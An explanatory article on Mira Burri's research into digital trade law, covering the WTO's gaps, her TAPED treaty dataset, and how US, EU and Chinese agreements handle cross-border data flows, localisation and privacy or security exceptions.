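# Mira Burri on US, EU and Chinese approaches to digital trade and data sovereignty

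## How trade agreements came to regulate data, and how Burri studies them

Mira Burri is professor of international economic and internet law at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland. She studies digital trade, meaning trade in goods and services that people order or receive electronically, and in particular the treaty rules on sending data between countries. States write most of those rules in bilateral and regional trade agreements outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States, the European Union and China want different things from such rules. All three also assert some form of data sovereignty, a right to decide how companies store, use and transfer data connected with their territory or people.

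Burri took her law degree in Sofia, wrote a doctoral thesis on EU competition law and worked at the World Trade Institute in Bern before moving to Lucerne in 2016, according to the University of Lucerne's *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*. She has been a full professor since March 2024, according to the World Trade Institute's *Curriculum Vitae Mira Burri* (2025). Between September 2021 and August 2026 she led Trade Law 4.0, a project for which she won 1.6 million euros from the European Research Council. The grant was the council's first to anyone at Lucerne, according to the University of Lucerne's *EU funding for research in digital trade law*.

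The project starts from the claim, made in the University of Lucerne's *Trade Law 4.0*, that industry has reached version 4.0 while "trade rules are grounded at 1.0". Burri's team set out to find which existing trade rules matter for data and how treaties reconcile economic aims with other ones, especially data protection. It then aimed to propose a design for trade law that can cope with changing technology.

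### From selling online to moving data

Burri's *Global Trade Governance in the Digital Era* (2025) divides trade law into four versions. Trade Law 1.0 covers analogue trade, and Trade Law 2.0 covers goods and services that firms sell online. Trade Law 3.0 adds advanced trade in services and global value chains, in which firms spread the stages of production over several countries. Trade Law 4.0 regulates an economy that runs on data.

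Ordering a car from a foreign website raises 2.0 questions, such as whether an electronic signature is legally valid and whether customs will accept paperless forms. If the car has networked sensors that report to the manufacturer's servers abroad, it also raises the 4.0 question of whether that data may leave the country. Burri uses "4.0" partly to describe the economy and partly to name a goal for the law, which is why a project that places trade rules at 1.0 can have 4.0 in its title.

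The first reason data became a trade question, on Burri's account, is that so much commerce depends on moving it across borders. This includes apps, cloud computing, outsourced services and connected devices, as well as factories that coordinate suppliers in several countries. In *The Impact of Digitalization on Global Trade Law*, Burri (2023) cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that global flows of goods, investment and data together added 7.8 trillion dollars to world output in 2014, with data responsible for 2.8 trillion. The estimate is old and comes from a consultancy's econometric model, so it is better evidence of why governments started paying attention than of what data flows are worth now.

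The other reason is that domestic laws with no obvious connection to trade began to act as trade barriers. Burri and Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrate this with the tools they used to write *What Are Digital Trade and Digital Trade Law?*. One was Zoom, which US authorities had investigated on national security grounds because of its connections to China. Another was Gmail, which they used while European data protection authorities were finding that other Google services broke EU law because they might transfer data to the United States.

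Some governments went further and required companies to store or process data inside the country, a practice known as data localisation. Burri names Russia, Turkey and China among those that adopted such measures, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance in 2013. Localisation raises costs and shuts out foreign firms, but she does not treat every such law as protectionism, because privacy or national security may justify it. She also points out that data protection can be too weak for trade as well as too strict, because consumers will not buy from foreign sellers they do not trust. The usual American complaint about European privacy law is that it is too strict.

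### What WTO law left open

In 1998, WTO members launched a Work Programme on Electronic Commerce to examine what the internet meant for trade in goods, trade in services and intellectual property. They gave it no mandate to negotiate, and it produced no new rules in two decades. Burri writes that, apart from some adjustments on information technology products and telecommunications, WTO law "is still in its pre-internet state".

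The clearest problem is classification. WTO law puts goods under one treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and services under another, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATT binds governments more tightly. Under the GATS, a government must give foreign suppliers market access only in the sectors and on the terms it has listed. A country's obligations to a foreign supplier therefore depend on how the supplier's product is classified.

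Burri notes that an online game, if it is a service at all, could be a computer service, a value-added telecommunications service, entertainment or an audiovisual service. A country might open its market for computer services but promise nothing on audiovisual ones, where governments often want to protect national culture. A foreign publisher would then have a claim if its game counted as a computer service, but not if the same game counted as audiovisual. Commitments differ most sharply between telecommunications and media, and digital products can fall on either side of that boundary.

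WTO law is still relevant, as Burri points out. Its ban on discriminating between trading partners applies whatever the technology, and WTO tribunals have settled several digital disputes, including one over online gambling and one over electronic payments. But tribunals decide one case at a time, and the WTO's dispute system has been in crisis for years.

WTO members have since lost the one digital commitment they all shared, a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, which they had regularly renewed from 1998. Burri wrote in 2023 that making it permanent would be the "bare minimum" for progress. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Cameroon, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports. The US government says in the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that Brazil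 and Turkey blocked an extension to 2030 that 164 members had accepted. The WTO's General Council has since met for two days without deciding on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Widespread new duties are unlikely in the short run because they are difficult to collect, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) points out.

### The move to trade agreements

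With the WTO deadlocked, governments negotiated digital trade rules outside it. The United States moved first, adopting a "Digital Agenda" in 2001 and writing it into more than a dozen trade agreements. Other countries copied the template in agreements with each other.

In Burri's reading, the resulting chapters on electronic commerce settle issues that the WTO left open and cover matters that its members had never negotiated. On the open issues, most chapters confirm that WTO rules apply to electronic commerce, and most make the ban on customs duties permanent between the parties. The permanent ban has mattered in practice since March 2026, though it looked like a formality when negotiators wrote it. Some of the new matters are practical and fairly uncontroversial, such as electronic signatures and paperless customs forms. The contentious ones concern data, because a promise to let data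 out of the country limits what a parliament can later decide about privacy or security. Trade lawyers call the freedom that a state keeps under a treaty its regulatory autonomy.

Since 2019 some governments have concluded digital economy agreements, which are treaties devoted solely to the digital economy. *Digital Economy Agreements* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer, 2025) counts ten as of November 2025. Negotiators of such a treaty do not have to trade a clause on paperless customs against a sugar quota, which may explain why these agreements cover more digital issues than ordinary trade agreements do.

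### TAPED, a dataset of treaty clauses

Any claim about what "most" trade agreements contain depends on an accurate count, and much of Burri's influence on the field comes from having done that counting. The resulting dataset, TAPED (Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic-commerce and Data), grew out of a Swiss research project that she led with Manfred Elsig of the University of Bern. She and Rodrigo Polanco presented it to other researchers in 2020, and her Lucerne team has expanded it since.

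Coders go through each trade agreement since 2000 with a list of questions, 130 at present, such as whether the treaty has a chapter on digital trade or mentions data flows. They search the whole text, since a relevant clause may be in a chapter on services or intellectual property. For most questions they enter 0 if the clause is absent, 1 if it is "soft" and 2 if it is "hard". Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2025) explain in *Codebook TAPED* that this depends on the verb, with "shall" making a commitment hard and "shall endeavour" making it soft.

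A tribunal may be unable to enforce a hard commitment in this sense, and the coders record enforceability separately. For example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020. TAPED lists its clause on data flows as binding, but the parties kept it out of the treaty's dispute settlement until a protocol took effect in March 2024.

Of the 433 trade agreements that states signed between January 2000 and November 2023, Burri counts 214 with provisions on digital trade and 122 with a dedicated chapter. Only 45 have rules on data flows and 35 on data localisation. The totals have moved between releases:

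| Date of count | Trade agreements | With digital trade provisions | With a dedicated chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 384 | 167 | 109 |
| November 2023 | 433 | 214 | 122 |
| September 2025 | 477 | 247 | 149 |

The last row comes from the codebook. The dataset's home page, Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller's *TAPED*, gives the number of agreements as "more than 467" as of September 2026 but has no breakdown, so the 2025 figures remain the latest full set.

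*The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) uses the same dataset for the same month but reports slightly different numbers, with 432 agreements, 49 with provisions on data flows and 32 on localisation. These differences are too small to matter. More importantly, the table does not show how fast the number of agreements grew. The total rose by 49 in the eleven months to November 2023, but states concluded only 49 agreements in the whole period from January 2020, so much of that rise must come from older treaties that the team added late. The totals also include treaties that never entered into force or that later ones replaced.

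Comparing older and newer treaties within a single release avoids the problem. Among the 383 agreements that states concluded from 2000 to 2019, Burri and colleagues find 30 with a clause on data flows, 14 of them binding. Among the 49 from January 2020 to November 2023, they find 19, of which 16 are binding. The share with such a clause rose from about 8 per cent to nearly 40. The overall share of treaties with data rules is low mostly because so many of the treaties date from before 2020, so it is a poor guide to what negotiators do today.

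Burri often compares agreements without following the usual country-by-country format. Her 2025 chapter starts from one treaty, the trans-Pacific agreement of 2018 (CPTPP), and sorts later ones by whether they go beyond it or fall short. The United States largely shaped that treaty's digital chapter before withdrawing. The CPTPP is a convenient baseline because so many later agreements copied its text, but using it means treating European and Chinese clauses as departures from an American design.

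### How a rule and its exception work together

How much freedom a state gives up by agreeing to data clauses depends on the exceptions, so counting the clauses cannot measure it. Suppose country A has promised country B that companies may move data freely between them. A then passes a law that hospitals must keep patient records on servers inside A. A cloud company from B loses its customers, and B brings a complaint. The law breaks the promise, but A can still win if it shows that the law fits an exception.

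Such exceptions are modelled on the WTO's general exceptions, Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS. A government that relies on them has to show that its measure serves an aim on a closed list, which includes public morals, health and, in the GATS, compliance with laws that protect the privacy of personal data. For most of these aims, the measure must also pass a necessity test, which means it may restrict trade no more than the aim requires. A tribunal considers how much the measure contributes to the aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. If encryption and a right to inspect foreign servers would protect the patients just as well, A's law fails the test. Even a law that passes can be ruled out if A applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions exist, or that disguises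 a restriction on trade.

Burri calls this test "extremely hard to pass", and the online gambling case supports her view. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States needed its ban on remote betting to protect public morals. But the defence failed because the United States had not shown that the ban also applied to domestic firms taking bets on horse races.

Negotiators of a trade agreement can copy the WTO exceptions, replace their closed list with an open phrase such as "legitimate public policy objective", or add a self-judging clause, which lets the state invoking the exception decide for itself whether its measure is necessary. Most of the disagreement between the US, the EU and China is over such choices.

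The approach that the United States shaped lets data flow freely by default, bans localisation, and allows restrictions only if they pass a necessity test. The EU lets data flow on condition that its partners accept the high standard of protection in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). China, as Burri and Chander describe it, also attaches conditions to data flows, but it justifies them on national security grounds, and they are stricter and leave room for protectionism.

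## The United States: free flow of data and the retreat from it

The American argument for letting data move freely starts with cloud services and international supply chains, which depend on cross-border transfers. Burri cites an estimate, now about ten years old, that half of the world's traded services are digital, so restricting data transfers often restricts the sale of services abroad. She also cites a Swedish Board of Trade study that found that small firms, as well as giants like Google, rely on such transfers. A large company can afford to build a data centre in each country that requires one, but a small exporter that rents space from a cloud provider usually cannot, and may stay out of the market.

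Supporters of free flow also suspect the motives behind localisation laws. A government can present a storage rule as a privacy measure when its main effect is to steer business to local data centres or keep data within reach of the police. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the official US case against data sovereignty laws in a cable to US diplomats on 18 February 2026. He argued that these laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, hold back AI and cloud services, and extend government control in ways that can "undermine civil liberties and enable censorship", according to the Reuters report in CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026).

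Burri accepts the economic part of this case, but she has doubts about the treaty clauses the United States wrote to act on it and about how much room they leave for other public aims.

### The clauses

The eleven countries left in the trans-Pacific agreement after the US withdrew kept its digital chapter word for word in the CPTPP. Article 14.11 requires each party to let businesses covered by the treaty transfer information abroad, "including personal information", in the course of their work. An earlier US agreement with South Korea had only soft language on such transfers. Article 14.13 forbids governments to require the use of local servers as a condition for doing business.

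Article 14.17 bars a government from demanding a program's source code, its human-readable text, from a foreign owner as a condition for letting the program into the market. Burri explains that software companies feared losing their intellectual property or having weaknesses in their code exposed. She adds that the clause may be a reaction to China, which had demanded source code from companies selling there.

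The first Trump administration took the template further in the USMCA, the agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA. Article 19.11 turns the duty to allow transfers into a prohibition on restricting them. Article 19.12 repeats the ban on localisation but drops the CPTPP's public policy exception, leaving governments only the treaty's general exceptions. Article 19.16 extends the protection of source code to algorithms, which the treaty defines so broadly, as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, that the word covers most of what software does.

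Two further articles have little to do with moving data. Article 19.17 bars governments from treating an online platform as the author of what its users post when deciding who is liable for harm. The rule matches Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, and Burri notes that the treaty secures that law while it is under attack over fake news and the power of platforms. Article 19.18 encourages governments to publish their data in machine-readable formats.

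The US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement of October 2019 repeats almost all of this and extends it to financial and insurance services. It also restricts governments from demanding the secrets of encrypted products as a condition of selling them.

| Subject | CPTPP | USMCA | US–Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | Art. 14.11 | Art. 19.11 | Art. 11 |
| Localisation | Art. 14.13 | Art. 19.12 | Art. 12 |
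| Source code | Art. 14.17 | Art. 19.16, with algorithms | Art. 17, with algorithms |
| Platform liability | none | Art. 19.17 | Art. 18 |
| Open government data | none | Art. 19.18 | Art. 20 |

### An exception without a list

Under the CPTPP, a government may still restrict data transfers to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective". The restriction must meet conditions that resemble those of the WTO exceptions, including a necessity test. Unlike WTO law, the CPTPP does not list the objectives that qualify.

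Burri thinks this gives governments more regulatory autonomy, because they can invoke aims that nobody thought of when the WTO lists were drawn up, but it also means they cannot know in advance which aims a tribunal will accept. For example, a country might keep its hospital data at home so that local firms can train AI systems on it. The government might call this competition policy, while a foreign rival would call it protectionism. The text does not settle the question, and even if a tribunal accepted the aim, the measure would still have to pass the necessity test.

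Burri also notes that WTO law prohibits arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, while the CPTPP omits the reference to similar conditions. It is therefore less clear under the CPTPP whether a government may treat a country with weak privacy law worse than one with strong privacy law.

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission of inquiry that hears Māori claims against the government under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, reported on the CPTPP in 2021. It found that the electronic commerce chapter exposed Māori to significant risks, including to their control over Māori data and traditional knowledge. The government had relied on the agreement's exceptions to deal with those risks, and the Tribunal held that this fell short of the government's duty to actively protect Māori interests. Burri concludes from the report that such an uncertain exception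 may be hard to reconcile with domestic interests. The Tribunal was judging New Zealand's duties to Māori, so its findings do not show how a trade tribunal would interpret Article 14.11.

### Trade before privacy

Burri mainly criticizes the American model for seeming to put trade before privacy. The CPTPP requires each party to have a legal framework that protects personal information, but it sets no minimum standard, and governments need only take account of international guidelines. It also encourages them to make their privacy regimes compatible, which on Burri's reading means treating lower standards as equivalent. The treaty precisely defines the duty to let data leave a country, but a weak law is enough to meet the duty to protect it. Burri connects this with American privacy law, which is fragmented and has relatively low standards.

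The USMCA is a little better on privacy. It refers to the privacy guidelines of the OECD and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and the parties recognise principles such as accountability and limits on data collection, though this is a much weaker commitment than a promise to enforce them.

*The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) is a much harsher critique, written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Rangel and Wallach work for an American anti-monopoly group, and the paper is polemical. It compares the USMCA with a 2021 agreement among the Mercosur countries of South America and with the EU's agreement with New Zealand, and finds that the USMCA constrains governments most.

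Rangel and colleagues point out that the USMCA clause protects transfers to any country a company chooses, not only transfers between the three parties. Mexico, for example, would need to justify stopping a Canadian firm from sending Mexican data to a fourth country with no privacy law. They also object that a government must prove its law necessary and cannot change the treaty later without every other party's consent. About three quarters of all countries already attach some condition to sending data abroad, so if the USMCA clause spread, it would conflict with many existing laws.

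They have little faith in the exceptions, and report that governments invoking the WTO versions to defend their policies failed in 46 of 48 attempts. The count comes from Rangel's earlier work for the campaign group Public Citizen. It covers only measures that another government chose to challenge, so it does not measure the odds facing an ordinary privacy law.

Project DISCO, a technology industry blog that defends open data rules, calls the same USMCA clauses the "gold standard" and recommends similar ones for an agreement with the United Kingdom, arguing that barriers will multiply without them. In his cable, Rubio told diplomats to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan and others set up in 2022 to support both data flows and data protection.

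Facts in the South Centre paper itself support a better reply. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all belong to the CPTPP, yet the European Commission accepts their data protection as adequate, in Canada's case only for commercial organisations. Membership has evidently not forced these countries to give up strong privacy laws. Other parties may simply not have wanted to challenge those laws, which is a weaker safeguard than a clear exception. Still, the record so far fits Burri's complaint about uncertainty better than the charge that the clauses make privacy regulation impossible.

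### The reversal of 2023

The United States had promoted binding rules on data flows at the WTO for more than two decades. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for provisions on data flows, localisation and source code in the electronic commerce talks among a group of WTO members. The office of the US Trade Representative said it wanted "policy space" to reconsider digital trade rules. Burri writes that the announcement came "rather surprisingly", since the United States had been one of the most active supporters of data flows. Less than a month later the US also dropped its digital trade proposals in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a forum with Asian and Pacific countries that it had launched in 2022.

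Katherine Tai, then Trade Representative, explained the retreat by saying that it would be "policy suicide" to fix strict international rules before Congress had decided how to regulate data privacy and security. In other words, the United States had begun to want the regulatory autonomy that its own clauses denied to other governments.

Sukumar and Basu (2025), in *The China Gambit*, think China was a large part of the explanation. They used statements and policy documents from the White House, the Trade Representative and the Commerce Department to build a timeline in which US officials warned about Chinese access to data, withdrew from binding commitments and restricted exports of data within a few years. Their best evidence is a February 2024 speech in which Tai explicitly linked the withdrawals to data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information.

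A timeline cannot show how much each motive mattered, and Sukumar and Basu admit that antitrust and workers' rights also played a part. They are careless with at least one date. They place a G7 statement on "trusted" data flows days before the withdrawal, but their own table puts it five months earlier. They also record that civil society groups were pressing Tai over the Indo-Pacific talks in January 2023, so the change probably looked less sudden to people following domestic politics than to people reading treaties.

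### American limits on sending data abroad

A few months after it dropped its data proposals, the US government moved to restrict some data exports. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to stop "countries of concern", including China, from obtaining Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The department issued its rule in January 2025, and the rule took effect on 8 April, under President Trump. Congress also passed a law, signed in April 2024, that prohibits data brokers from transferring certain sensitive data to foreign adversaries or entities they control.

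These measures are hard to reconcile with the treaties. If a Canadian company in the United States wanted to send a large set of Americans' genetic data to a laboratory in China, Article 19.11 would protect the transfer, since it covers any destination, but the Justice Department's rule would prohibit it. The United States would have to rely on an exception, as country A did with its hospital records.

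Rangel and colleagues argue that such policies "fundamentally conflict" with binding rules on data flows and that the exceptions would not reliably protect them. This seems too strong for the bulk data rule, since the United States could also invoke the USMCA's self-judging clause on essential security. Another of their examples, a requirement that cloud contractors store defence data on American soil, would not breach the US–Japan agreement, which Burri lists among those that largely exclude government procurement and government data. Their argument is more convincing for privacy or competition laws that no government could plausibly call a matter of national security.

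### What Washington asks for now

The second Trump administration has kept the restrictions on sending data to adversaries and gone back to demanding openness from everyone else. In a February 2026 cable, Rubio called for "a more assertive international data policy" and described the GDPR as unnecessarily burdensome.

The retreat is clearest in the new trade deals. Rangel and colleagues quote the agreement with Malaysia, under which Malaysia must facilitate digital trade by "ensuring the cross-border transfer of data by electronic means across trusted borders". Cambodia's agreement has an equivalent clause. Neither agreement requires the United States to do the same, or to give up its right to require local storage. The USMCA protects transfers to any destination, whereas "trusted borders" is narrower and presumably leaves room to object to transfers to China.

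Other deals are less advanced or less public. In May 2025 the US and the UK committed to negotiating "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions", according to the USTR's *Fact Sheet*. On 17 November 2026 Trump and Thailand's prime minister announced that an agreement was substantially concluded, but Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete' but Publish No Tariff Terms* (2026) describes a short joint statement without detailed terms.

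The government also claims authority over some data outside its borders. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when US authorities lawfully demand it, even if the servers are abroad, though providers can contest some orders that conflict with foreign law. On 23 November 2026 Rubio told diplomats to defend the act against foreign critics, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Rubio insisted that the act should not be confused with China's rules on access to data. The act does differ from those rules, for example because American courts can review demands, but it still asserts sovereignty over data held in other countries.

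The United States still wants other governments to let data flow freely, except to its adversaries. Most data also leaves the United States more or less freely, because the new restrictions target particular countries and sensitive kinds of data. However, the US government will no longer commit to free flow itself. It used to offer partners a data-flow rule that bound both sides, but the rule in its deals with Malaysia and Cambodia binds only those two countries.

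The older US commitments on data flows are still law. Sukumar and Basu call the USMCA the only binding US agreement on data flows, but the agreement with Japan contains the same binding duty. The US declined to renew the USMCA on 1 July 2026, as Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew* (2026) reports, but it stays in force until 2036, with yearly reviews, according to Mendoza (2026) in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*. Burri's reading of the American model is therefore still a good guide to these treaties, and to the CPTPP, which binds a dozen countries but not the United States, which designed its digital chapter. It is a poorer guide to current US policy, because Burri looks for regulatory autonomy mainly in the exceptions to data clauses, while the United States has since 2023 secured its autonomy mostly by declining to sign new clauses.

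## The European Union and China: privacy and security as grounds for restricting data

The EU and China sign treaties that promise free flow of data, but they attach wide exceptions that let them restrict it. The EU justifies its exceptions mainly on privacy grounds, and China mainly on security grounds.

### Privacy as a right outside the bargain

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009, gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. That right would offer little protection if it ended at the EU's border. If a clinic in Lyon could send a patient's file to a country with no privacy law, the recipient could sell it and the patient would have little recourse under French law.

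The GDPR therefore regulates the transfer itself. A company may send personal data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. To send it elsewhere, the company normally needs a safeguard, such as a standard contract with the recipient, and must check that the receiving country's law does not undermine that safeguard. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced these conditions strictly. It struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

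EU trade negotiators therefore have little to offer. In 2017 the Court ruled that the EU could not conclude an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it were incompatible with the Charter. A trade agreement that gave away part of the GDPR would run the same risk. American negotiators can trade a privacy rule for market access if Congress agrees, but the European Parliament has no power to override the Charter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the EU institutions, therefore insists in *Opinion 27/2025 on the Proposals for Council Decisions* (2025) that talks on trade and on data protection "must follow separate tracks".

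### The clauses Burri describes

Burri (2021), in *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, describes the EU as a late mover. Its 2016 agreement with Canada required privacy laws but had no rule on data flows, and its 2018 agreement with Japan committed the parties only to reconsidering the matter within three years. In February 2018 the Commission published standard clauses, known as the horizontal provisions, which became the template for agreements with the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

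The EU's template starts with a list of prohibited restrictions, such as requiring companies to use local servers or to store data in the country. A government has to justify a restriction only if it is one of the kinds listed. The CPTPP instead imposes a general duty to allow transfers, so governments have to justify any restriction.

A separate article declares data protection a fundamental right. It also contains what Burri calls "a paragraph on data sovereignty", which lets each party adopt the safeguards it "deems appropriate" for personal data, including rules on sending the data abroad. Nothing else in the agreement may affect the protection those safeguards give. The paragraph itself does not use the term "data sovereignty", but the term fits because the EU, like China, is reserving the power to decide when personal data may leave.

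The parties also agree to review the rules on data flows within three years, and either may propose changes to the list at any time. They reaffirm their right to regulate for legitimate aims such as public health and cultural diversity.

Burri contrasts the EU's approach with the CPTPP, under which a tribunal decides objectively whether a restriction is necessary. She calls the EU's test subjective because the government imposing the safeguard judges whether it is appropriate, and she concludes that the EU "reserves ample regulatory leeway".

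That reading of the privacy paragraph is fair, but Burri overstates the right to regulate by treating it as a broad carve-out. The parties only "reaffirm" this right and do not say that it overrides their other obligations. *The Australia-EU FTA Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, accepts that such a clause may guide interpretation but does not treat it as "a substitute for well-crafted exceptions". The EU's treaty with Singapore supports this view because it contains a separate exception for public policy aims, which would have been unnecessary if the right to regulate already covered them.

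The EU has not insisted on the template in every negotiation. Burri found in 2021 that its agreement with Vietnam mentioned neither data flows nor privacy, that the draft with Chile had no rules on either, and that the draft with Indonesia had only a placeholder for data flows. None of the three countries then had a privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Such a law would have made the clauses easier to negotiate, so the EU seems to have found its template easiest to agree with countries that already had similar protections and therefore needed it least.

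### Singapore, Korea and Australia

The EU has since agreed on three more texts. The agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). South Korea signed its agreement on 10 June, as MLex's *EU and South Korea sign digital trade agreement* (2026) reports, though ratification was still pending.

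The EU and Australia concluded talks on their free trade agreement on 24 March. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published the text in *Chapter 11 Digital Trade* (2026), though it may still change slightly. The two sides had no signing date in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Australia deepen security ties amid trade pact completion* (2026). Beef Central's *Greens back Australia-EU Free Trade Agreement's ratification* (2026) reports that support from the Greens has since cleared the way for Australia's parliament to ratify the agreement in 2027.

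All three texts keep the ban on localisation, but their privacy paragraphs differ from the one Burri analysed:

| | 2018 template | Singapore | Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards a party "deems appropriate" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nothing in the agreement may affect privacy safeguards | yes | no | no | no |
| The party's law must offer general routes for transfers | no | yes | yes | yes |

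The last row matters most. Under the Singapore treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), a party may still take the privacy measures it deems appropriate, but only if its law provides "instruments enabling transfers under conditions of general application". The GDPR meets this condition with its adequacy decisions and standard contracts, but a law that simply banned personal data from leaving the country would not.

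The Australian text protects "any measure to protect personal data and privacy", subject to the same condition. A tribunal could therefore ask whether a measure serves privacy, but not whether a milder one would have been enough. Burri's word "subjective" describes the Singapore treaty better than the Australian one, but neither has a necessity test for privacy.

The EU has moved closer to the CPTPP on public aims other than privacy. The Singapore treaty lets a government restrict data for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the restriction passes a necessity test, and a footnote requires that phrase to be read objectively. The footnote's examples include social cohesion, cybersecurity, trustworthy AI and protection against disinformation. A privacy rule thus faces a lighter test than a rule against disinformation in the same treaty. This difference makes sense only if one accepts the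 EU's premise that data protection has a special status.

All three texts omit a sentence that was meant to spare the EU from defending its privacy laws under the strict tests of WTO law, and the EDPS fears that the EU may now have to defend them. This fear seems exaggerated for the GDPR's ordinary rules on transfers, since the new paragraphs still override the rest of the agreement. It is more justified where the EU might order particular companies to keep particular data in Europe, because such an order may not count as a condition "of general application".

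The supervisor also asked why the EU needed to negotiate with Korea on data flows when it had already found Korean privacy law adequate in 2021. One answer is that an adequacy decision covers only personal data leaving Europe, so it doesn't help a European manufacturer that wants to bring machine data back from a Korean factory.

### Whether the privacy clause shelters protectionism

A government that can choose its own privacy safeguards could use them to shield local firms from competition. For example, it could cite privacy to make foreign health apps go through a slow and costly approval process before they send any data home. The EU would find it hard to object, because its clauses bind both sides equally.

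The EDPS replies that the 2018 template is a balanced compromise. It lets the EU challenge protectionist measures abroad, such as unjustified localisation, and prevents its partners from using a trade agreement to lower the protection the Charter guarantees. European companies must also follow the GDPR, so the law does not single out foreign companies.

This defends the EU's motives better than it defends the clause, which also protects a dishonest government. The newer condition is a more convincing answer, because it excludes both a total ban on exports and a rule aimed at one foreign company. It is also the part of the new texts that the EDPS has doubts about. Even under this condition, a government could offer a general route for transfers but make it so expensive that only large firms used it, and no tribunal could ask whether a cheaper safeguard would have worked.

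### What RCEP promises and takes back

Burri approaches China mostly through RCEP, which China signed in November 2020 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). She calls it the first agreement with digital trade provisions that includes China, but China's 2015 agreements with Australia and South Korea already had electronic commerce chapters. Neither chapter has a rule on free data flows.

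The main rules in RCEP resemble the CPTPP's. Article 12.14 bars governments from requiring businesses to use local servers as a condition for operating in the country, and Article 12.15 bars them from blocking data transfers that a business needs for its work. Both articles allow exceptions for a legitimate public policy objective, as long as the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade. But a footnote lets "the implementing Party", the government imposing the measure, decide whether it is necessary.

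Both articles also let a government take any measure "that it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and bar other parties from disputing such measures. The parties also excluded the whole chapter from RCEP's dispute settlement, so a government that objects can ask for consultations and then take the matter to a joint committee, but it cannot go to a tribunal.

Burri has judged these clauses differently over time. In 2021 she wrote that the exceptions "essentially undermine the impact of the made commitments" and leave room for data protectionism, naming China and Vietnam as countries that could control data without further justification. By 2025 she was describing RCEP and ASEAN's agreement on electronic commerce as a flexible and pragmatic "Asian regionalism model". She cited Neha Mishra and Ana Maria Palacio Valencia, who argue that a gradual approach suits countries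 at different stages of digital development and may lead to consensus later.

The clauses had not changed in the meantime, but the 2025 chapter was written for a project on ASEAN's digital future, which may partly explain the difference in tone. Both judgments can be right, since an unenforceable promise may still draw cautious governments into discussion, even if it does very little for a company that needs to move its data now.

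Fifteen governments negotiated RCEP, and several wanted room for their own restrictions, so it is better evidence of what China will accept than of what China would write alone. Neither of Burri's papers presents it as simply China's model.

### China's position and the scholars who describe it

China's proposals in the WTO talks on electronic commerce are more direct evidence. Burri reports that China was among the most active participants but wanted to focus on goods bought online and the related payment and delivery services. It held that data flows should be subject to security and comply with each country's laws, and that members needed more exploratory discussion before negotiating on them. Burri thought China was unlikely to change its position, given its domestic laws and concern with national security, though she saw its interest in joining the CPTPP as a possible sign of reform.

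Elsewhere she mentions China mostly in passing, such as when she discusses censorship or content industries' complaints about piracy. For China's data laws, she refers readers to Henry Gao, a trade lawyer at Singapore Management University, whose chapter *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* appeared in a book she edited.

Gao and others give a sharper picture of a Chinese model. In Gao's account, all three powers claim sovereignty over data, but the United States places it with companies, the EU with individuals and China with the state. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School similarly contrasts market-driven, rights-driven and state-driven regulation in *Digital Empires* (2023). Gao also links China's trade position to its internet companies, above all Alibaba, which grew by selling goods, while Google and Facebook sold services that depend on moving data.

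Gao's scheme explains why the term "sovereignty" can justify both a European privacy rule and a Chinese security review. It has fit the United States less well since 2024, when the US government began restricting data exports on national security grounds. It also leaves out the rights that Chinese law now gives individuals against companies.

### Security in Chinese law

China justifies its control of data by what data reveals in bulk. A spy could use a record of every taxi ride to and from a defence ministry to learn who works there and when they are busy, though a single ride would be of no interest. In 2021 Chinese regulators began a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan. The Snowden disclosures had already given Beijing reason to distrust American technology firms. A government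 with these fears also has reason to refuse a necessity test, because proving the danger to a foreign tribunal might mean disclosing its intelligence. The American rule on bulk data rests on similar reasoning.

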